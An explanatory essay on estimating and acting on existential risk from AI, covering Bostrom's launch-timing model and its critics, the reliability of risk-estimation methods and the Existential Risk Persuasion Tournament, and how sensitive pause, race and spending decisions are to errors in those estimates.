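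Houlden also considers a six-month pause that cuts AI's yearly extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming AI would bring 30% growth. The pause is worthwhile only if η is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. In those cases it raises the value of the future by up to 3.27%. Otherwise, postponing growth lowers that value by up to about 0.4%. Houlden's published figures for the best length of a pause are unreliable, because in August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind them. The corrected code does find cases in which some pause is best.

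### What else do people alive today want?

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today and focuses mostly on their well-being rather than what they want. Häggström doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and points out that Bostrom does not discuss consent.

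Häggström accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. On this account, Bostrom can encourage people to hurry, then say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom has replied to similar complaints that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is correct by itself, but that it may be part of a better one. Working out what different views imply is normal in philosophy, and Bostrom says openly in the paper that his argument is restricted to one view. But in the conclusion he calls surgery the appropriate comparison without repeating this restriction, so the critics have a point about how people will read it.

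Jan Kulveit, another critic, notes that living people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Even a person-affecting view could count those wishes. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since grandparents may want to delay AI for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren may want to speed it up for their grandparents' sake. His argument doesn't cover the wish for humanity to continue, which he leaves to the impersonal analysis he put off.

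It is hard to tell how strong that wish is. One of Bostrom's defenders cites a survey in which people, when asked in the plainest way, did not consider human extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom adds that governments spend far more on current citizens than on future ones. Habryka, a reader, replies that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist. Habryka also asks what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned like this. To illustrate with an invented figure, if ten generations in a row had each accepted a 20% risk of extinction for a chance at immortality, humanity would have had about an 11% chance of surviving them all.

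Even a modest wish for humanity to continue can greatly lengthen the optimal wait in Bostrom's timing model. One reader recalculated the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they should wait 11 years instead of 8 months. The longer wait would cut the launch risk from about 19% to about 6%, and reduce their life expectancy from about 1,120 more years to about 1,008.

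### Who gains, and who pays?

Bostrom notes that the launch risk can also stand for the share of the population that a launch would kill. In the simplest calculation, killing 97% of people so that the other 3% live for 1,400 years is slightly better than leaving everyone with 40 years, because the average is then 42 years per person. A reader objects that almost everyone would find this horrible. The reader adds that a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse for anyone who cares about the future, because a surviving 3% could at least rebuild.

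Bostrom replies that the calculation ignores fairness, and that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not. This is a reason to treat the two cases differently, but it doesn't explain why gambling with everyone's life is acceptable. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population, but warns that many people consider the chance of extinction worse. Accounting for that view would lower his limits.

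The gains might also go to very few people. If only 3,000 billionaires got the 1,400 years, average remaining life would rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and the highest risk worth taking would be about one in 80,000. People could also suffer fates worse than death. One reader fears that whoever controls superintelligence will use it to keep everyone else powerless forever. In an invented and extreme case, where every failed launch led to 1,400 years of a life as bad as the successful one would be good, the highest risk worth taking would fall from 97% to about 49%.

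### Would every generation postpone the launch again?

One reader suspects that Bostrom's timing model would never lead to a launch. If the best wait under the model is three years today, and people alive a year from now also have 40 years left on average, the best wait then would presumably be three years again.

The planned launch date doesn't keep moving back as long as safety research continues to reduce the risk, because the model sets a level of risk at which to launch AI, and the date follows from it. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years. A year later, the risk is 45% and the best wait is 8.4 years. But if research stopped before the risk had fallen far enough, people would have no reason to wait before launching, and the model would have to compare launching immediately with never launching.

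Real people might still keep postponing the launch. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always decides to wait another moment. Even people with consistent preferences could collectively keep delaying, if those in charge were always healthy and middle-aged and preferred to wait a few decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he worries about it more if a single dominant developer or an international body controls the timing.

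### What if superintelligence adds fewer years?

The case for an early launch depends heavily on a large gain in lifespan that only superintelligence can bring. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait before launch is 9.4 years if success extends remaining life to 1,400 years, but about 20 years if it extends remaining life to only 60. If superintelligence would give people 1,400 years but ordinary medicine would give them 100 more years anyway (an invented figure), the best wait is about 17 years.

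Several readers think better medicine could come without superintelligence, or that people could preserve their bodies or brains for later revival. Bostrom agrees that progress on either would justify a longer wait, but notes that longevity research has been slow and that very few people choose preservation. He also models a sharp fall in death rates once AGI becomes possible. In the scenario with the 1.3-year pause, at a starting risk of 50%, this lengthens the best pause to 6.3 years, or to about 15 with a lower discount rate. One reader complains that he never estimates how likely such a fall is. For a thirty-year-old, who might live to benefit from fifty years of medical research, that probability could matter as much as the launch risk.

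## How far can the estimates be trusted, and which decisions survive their errors?

Anyone relying on an estimate of existential risk can look at how its author arrived at it and work out how wrong the estimate would have to be to change their decision.

### How people arrive at their estimates

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify…* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 66 sources that discuss how likely existential catastrophes are. It describes ten methods for estimating that likelihood and rates each one informally.

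| Method | How it works | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Reason from general facts, such as our place in human history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Project from smaller events, or multiply the chances of a few steps | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Map the combinations of failures that would cause a catastrophe | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
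| Bayesian networks | Do the same, but let failures affect one another | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large models | Apply a climate, epidemic or asteroid model to extreme cases | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Weigh the evidence informally | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Average many people's answers | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
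| Weighted surveys | Give some people's answers more weight, for example for a better record | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | Train experts, or have them compare reasons and revise their answers | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Let people bet on the outcome | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Extrapolation works best for natural hazards such as asteroids, because astronomers can count small impacts and infer how much rarer large ones are. But a short record can mislead. If asteroids of a certain size had a 0.4% chance of hitting Earth each year, there would be a 67% chance of no hits in a century, and someone who counted only hits would probably estimate the risk at zero. Counting near misses helps correct this. We also couldn't have observed a catastrophe that killed everyone, so humanity's survival to date is weaker evidence of safety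 than it seems.

Researchers often estimate the probability of an unprecedented event by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that would lead to it. Lipsitch and Inglesby used this method to estimate the risk of a laboratory pandemic, and so did Fouchier, but the two estimates differ by a factor of millions. Errors compound when every step is wrong in the same direction. In a chain of four steps, if each probability is twice as high as it should be, the final one is 16 times too high. But the errors will rarely all go in the same direction, so multiplying the lowest values for every step, and then the highest, gives too wide a range.

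Of the sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. These included every source on AI. Surveys can reduce individual errors, but not the biases that most respondents share, and the median answers to separate questions can't be reliably multiplied together. Suppose one expert puts the chance of superintelligence at 10% and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 90%. A second expert's estimates are 50% and 10%, and a third's are 90% and 50%. Multiplying the two medians gives a 25% chance of extinction, but multiplying each expert's estimates gives 9%, 5% and 45%, with a median of 9%.

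Beard and colleagues think researchers should use structured elicitation much more, especially for AI. In the Delphi technique, for example, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's reasons and then answer again. Follow-up questions can also help. When David Manheim asked specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they tended to dismiss the idea. After he asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible and what properties such a disease would need, only one still called it impossible.

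### Baum's reply

In a summary for GCRI, Baum concludes from these ratings that there are no shortcuts to good risk analysis, because the methods that produce better results are harder to use. All three methods that Beard and colleagues rate as highly accessible score low or very low for usefulness.

He also objects that most of the reviewed studies don't estimate the probability of existential catastrophe, even by Beard and colleagues' own definition, which includes the collapse of civilisation. For example, a study of the likelihood of nuclear war doesn't cover whether the survivors could cope with the aftermath, a question that needs a quite different kind of research.

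Baum notes that quantifying a risk arguably matters only when it affects a decision. Officials often make important decisions without such numbers, and may learn more from the analysis behind a number than from the number. For instance, a fault tree can show which safeguard would prevent the most failures even if its estimate of the overall probability is badly wrong.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accept that there is a trade-off between rigour and ease of use, but reply that researchers could easily improve both. Most people can learn to judge how uncertain they are with a few hours of training, and writing down one's reasoning takes little effort, yet Beard, Rowe and Fox found that few people who published estimates had done either. So Baum is probably right about the best available work, but much of the existing work has simple faults that a small research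 group could fix.

### An experiment in persuasion

In 2020 Beard and colleagues could find no forecasts from superforecasters about human extinction. Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. The tournament had four stages over several months, according to the institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored yet, so the organisers paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other people's forecasts.

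The table gives the median estimates for 2100. The figures for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the figures for nuclear war come from a reader's comment below it.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
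| Human extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

Few participants changed their minds, despite the bonuses. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this hard to explain if participants were carefully weighing evidence. It makes more sense if they were looking for support for what they already believed and had little fear of being proved wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

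Some participants blame the format. One wanted calls instead of comment threads, and another remembers waiting so long for feedback, over a week, that they had forgotten the subject by the time it came. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not have been typical. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

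The wording of the questions may matter even more. In a related survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in…") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expects a smaller effect on people who are used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. That is likely, but if the ratio were a thousand times smaller, the estimates would still differ by a factor of a thousand, and nobody had tested the effect on the experts.

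By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across this and three other AI tests, the experts had given the actual results an average chance of 25% and the superforecasters 10%. Both groups had overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

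Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed nothing would change or current trends would continue. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual. People who did well on the short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about existential risk than those who did badly.

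These scores weaken the usual reason for preferring the superforecasters' low estimates, which is their better record, but they don't show that the experts are right about extinction. Someone whose low estimate depended on slow AI progress should probably raise it, but many participants disagreed about what advanced AI would do, and the scored questions hardly cover that. More questions will resolve in 2030.

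### The case against using AI risk probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should disregard such estimates. They think that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic and that all three fail for AI.

Forecasters can't estimate the risk of extinction from AI from the frequency of similar events, as a car insurer does with crashes, because it has no good reference class. Animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide little evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Nobody has a theory that predicts technological progress and politics in the way that physics helps predict asteroid impacts. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgment, which varies enormously. The middle half of the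 estimates from the tournament's AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good track record can't show whether a forecaster overestimates rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, their forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred, and the difference in their scores on that event is tiny. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

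These numbers are so large because most of the questions are about fairly likely events. A test made up of rare events would be much quicker. If someone correctly gave each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, there would be only a 5% chance that none of them happened. So researchers can detect a general habit of overestimating rare events, but they still wouldn't know whether people who avoid it in other fields also avoid it for AI.

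Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may raise the estimates further. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so someone unsure between 0.01% and 1% does best to report the average, about 0.5%. That average is the right number for calculating expected losses, though Narayanan and Kapoor see reporting it as a bias.

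Their other objection is about legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could reasonably accept, and one group's guess about extinction is not enough. This objection applies much more to licences for AI models than to safety research, which restricts nobody.

### Does doubt favour doing nothing?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably raise existential risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader, replies that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would increase it.

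The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. To ignore the risk of extinction from AI, a government would therefore need good evidence that the risk is extremely low. Showing that the high estimates are unreliable doesn't provide that evidence.

Declining to state a probability doesn't avoid the problem either, because any decision about money implies one. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, $10 billion for AI safety pays for itself if it cuts the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.0015 percentage points. A government that uses cost-benefit analysis and turns the programme down is acting as if the true reduction is smaller, whether or not any official has written down a number. (It could have other reasons, such as doubts about its right to spend the money.)

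In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on who may build advanced AI. They argue that if only a few companies may build it, a flaw in one model can affect everything that relies on it, and only those companies' staff have the access that safety research needs. The policy also fails badly if someone steals or leaks a model. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong.

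These reasons are sensible, but they are judgments about an unprecedented future, with no reference class or theory behind them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that part of their programme, promoting competition and openly released models, might make a superintelligence harder to control, but they still recommend that governments pursue it cautiously. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they also concede that limiting access to advanced AI might help in the short run. They argue that this would gain at most a few months before open models caught up, and that the urgent task is to use that time to strengthen defences.

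Another reader of their first essay raises a difficulty with estimating how much an intervention would change the risk. We can at least estimate the risk from asteroids if nobody acts, but it is unclear what nobody acting would mean for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable in the ordinary course of building products.

### How wrong can each estimate be?

The estimates are often poor, but it takes a much larger error to change some decisions than others. The table varies one estimate at a time and holds the rest constant.

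| Decision | Estimate | Value used | Decision reverses at | Error it can bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the $400 billion US programme, cautious inputs | Cut in risk this decade | 0.1 points | 0.062 points | 1.6 times too high |
| The same, with Shulman and Thornley's preferred cut | Cut in risk this decade | 0.5 points | 0.062 points | 8 times too high |
| Buy its pandemic measures for ordinary pandemics alone | Cut in yearly risk | 0.2 points | 0.19 points | 1.07 times too high |
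| Spend on AI safety, Jones's corrected model | Extinction risk within ten years | 10% | 2.4% | 4 times too high |
| Race to AGI, invented example | Accident risk that racing adds | 4 points | 5.6 points | 1.4 times too low |
| Delay superintelligence, McAleese's numbers | Other existential risk per year | 0.09% | 2% | about 20 times too low |

The government programme depends mainly on how well its measures work, so surveys asking experts what particular measures would achieve might be more useful to a treasury than another survey about existential risk.

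Whether a decision to spend on AI safety survives errors in the risk estimate depends on the size of the budget. Jones's corrected model recommends spending 15.8% of GDP a year if the risk over a decade is 10%, and nothing if it is 2.4%, so an error well within the range of expert disagreement could waste trillions of dollars. The tournament experts' estimate of a 3% risk by 2100 would justify some spending in this model if all the risk fell within one decade, but not if it were spread evenly, at about 0.4% a decade.

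Current budgets are much less vulnerable to errors in the risk estimates. Preventing one basis point of extinction risk to Americans is worth about $340 billion at $10 million per life, so the roughly $1.8 billion that the main funders expect to give in 2026 has to remove only about a two-hundredth of a basis point to be worth spending. Even on the superforecasters' figures, that is about a thousandth of the AI risk in a decade. The money could still do harm, but an error in the estimated level of risk is unlikely to make the spending a poor use of money.

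Moral assumptions can matter as much as the probabilities. In one calculation in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove a long-run extinction risk that seems almost negligible. The share is particularly large if the planner is patient and AI would otherwise bring rapid growth.

Of the large decisions, whether to race is the most sensitive to errors in the estimates. In the invented example, the decision reverses if racing raises the accident risk to 16% instead of 14%, or if the rival's risk of unwelcome use is 22% instead of 30%. No survey or model can currently distinguish between such numbers. A developer whose estimates favor racing or holding back by such a small margin has little reason to be confident in that choice.

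Disagreement about the level of risk matters less in risk-risk trade-offs, which often depend on the ratio between two risks. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks. The experts' medians for AI and nuclear war are each seven or eight times the superforecasters', so both groups consider AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. But the ratios don't always match. The superforecasters consider extinction from nuclear war about seven times as likely as extinction from an engineered pathogen, while Ord considers existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics about 33 times as likely as existential catastrophe from nuclear war.

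The case for delay looks robust on McAleese's numbers. With a launch risk of 50%, waiting would become harmful only if safety research were more than about 20 times less productive than McAleese assumes. The margin is smaller with Ord's 10%. If waiting until 2040 halved that risk, the delay would lower total risk as long as the background risk was below about 0.39% a year, roughly four times Ord's figure. These margins leave out the chance that a less careful rival launches first, which could by itself make delay harmful. Even if the estimates are correct, delay could also be the wrong choice if only the interests of people now alive count.

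### When is it worth paying to find out?

When a decision is close, one option is to improve the estimate before acting. The invented action that removes 5% of one risk and adds 10% to another shows how much this could be worth. Suppose the second risk is equally likely to be 3% or 6%. The action then lowers total risk by 0.2 percentage points in one case and raises it by 0.1 points in the other:

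expected change without research = ½ × (−0.2) + ½ × (+0.1) = −0.05 points.

So it is better to act than to do nothing. If research could reveal the true figure first, people would act only when the second risk was 3%:

expected change with research = ½ × (−0.2) + ½ × 0 = −0.1 points.

The research is worth the difference, 0.05 percentage points, or five basis points. At NunoSempere's median price for AI safety research, about $27 million per basis point, that comes to about $135 million. Across his full range of prices, it would be worth from $9 million to over $6 billion.

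This is the most anyone should pay for the research, because it assumes the research is always right. If a study were right 80% of the time, it would be worth two basis points, or $54 million. If it were right less than two-thirds of the time, it would be worth nothing, because acting would still have the better expected result even if the study put the second risk at 6%.

Research is also worthless when no possible finding would change the decision. If the second risk were either 1% or 4%, people would be somewhat more unsure about its size, but the action would help in both cases. This is Baum's point that risks should be quantified only to inform decisions. It suggests spending research money on close, high-stakes decisions, such as whether to race, before trying to determine whether AI risk is nearer 10% or 20%.

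Information can also do harm. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) explains that, under a broad range of conditions, rational people should expect to do at least as well if they learn more before they act. This guarantee does not hold in some strategic situations. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, for example, teams that learn one another's capabilities often take less care. The calculation above also leaves out the time research takes, and an answer that takes ten years comes too late for a danger that arrives in five.

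### Choosing without a reliable number

Deep uncertainty means that people can't agree on the probabilities, or even on which model to use. More research may not end it soon. But *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that evidence is still available as uncertainty grows, though its type changes from measurements of the system itself to experiments on similar systems, the history of comparable transitions, and theory. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that such evidence can't support a precise probability. It may still support a range, which is enough if the decision would be the same at both ends.

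The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses one set of terms for how likely something is and another for how confident it is in that judgment. If existential risk estimates were reported this way, a government would know whether "5%" was based on a lot of good evidence or on one person's guess, and could leave a wider margin for error if it was a guess.

People who disagree about AI risk can sometimes agree on what to do. Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting, whistleblower protection, early warning systems and more technical expertise in government, which they expect to help however AI develops. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a similar conclusion from nearly the opposite forecast, that AI will more likely than not cause explosive progress this century. Much of the preparation costs little if that never happens, and governments that wait for certainty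 will be too late to prepare.

Some of these policies also produce better evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that governments should for now aim mainly for rules that help people identify and study the risks, rather than a complete set of limits on what companies may do. Otherwise a government could keep postponing action for lack of evidence that it never tried to collect. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to seek evidence actively, so there is more agreement here than the argument about probabilities suggests.

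Reversible steps are valuable for the same reason as research, because people can learn from the first results. Suppose the invented action could start on a small scale and stop as soon as it proved harmful, after a tenth of the damage. Then

expected change = ½ × (−0.2) + ½ × (+0.01) = −0.095 points,

which is almost as good as knowing the answer in advance. This works only if the harm becomes visible in time. A rise in the yearly chance of extinction from 0.1% to 0.2% might leave no trace until it was too late, so people would have to watch for smaller accidents and near misses.

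Launching a superintelligence or publishing a powerful model's weights may be impossible to undo, while a pause can end. This favours waiting when the arguments are otherwise balanced. But some effects of a pause outlast it, such as a stock of unused computing power or a rival's new lead, and governments don't always give up emergency powers. Kapoor and Narayanan mention the American controls on encryption software, which courts and officials eventually rolled back, and the surveillance that expanded after terrorists began using dynamite. A restriction that expires unless legislators renew it would be easier to reverse than a permanent licensing system, although companies might wait for it to lapse.
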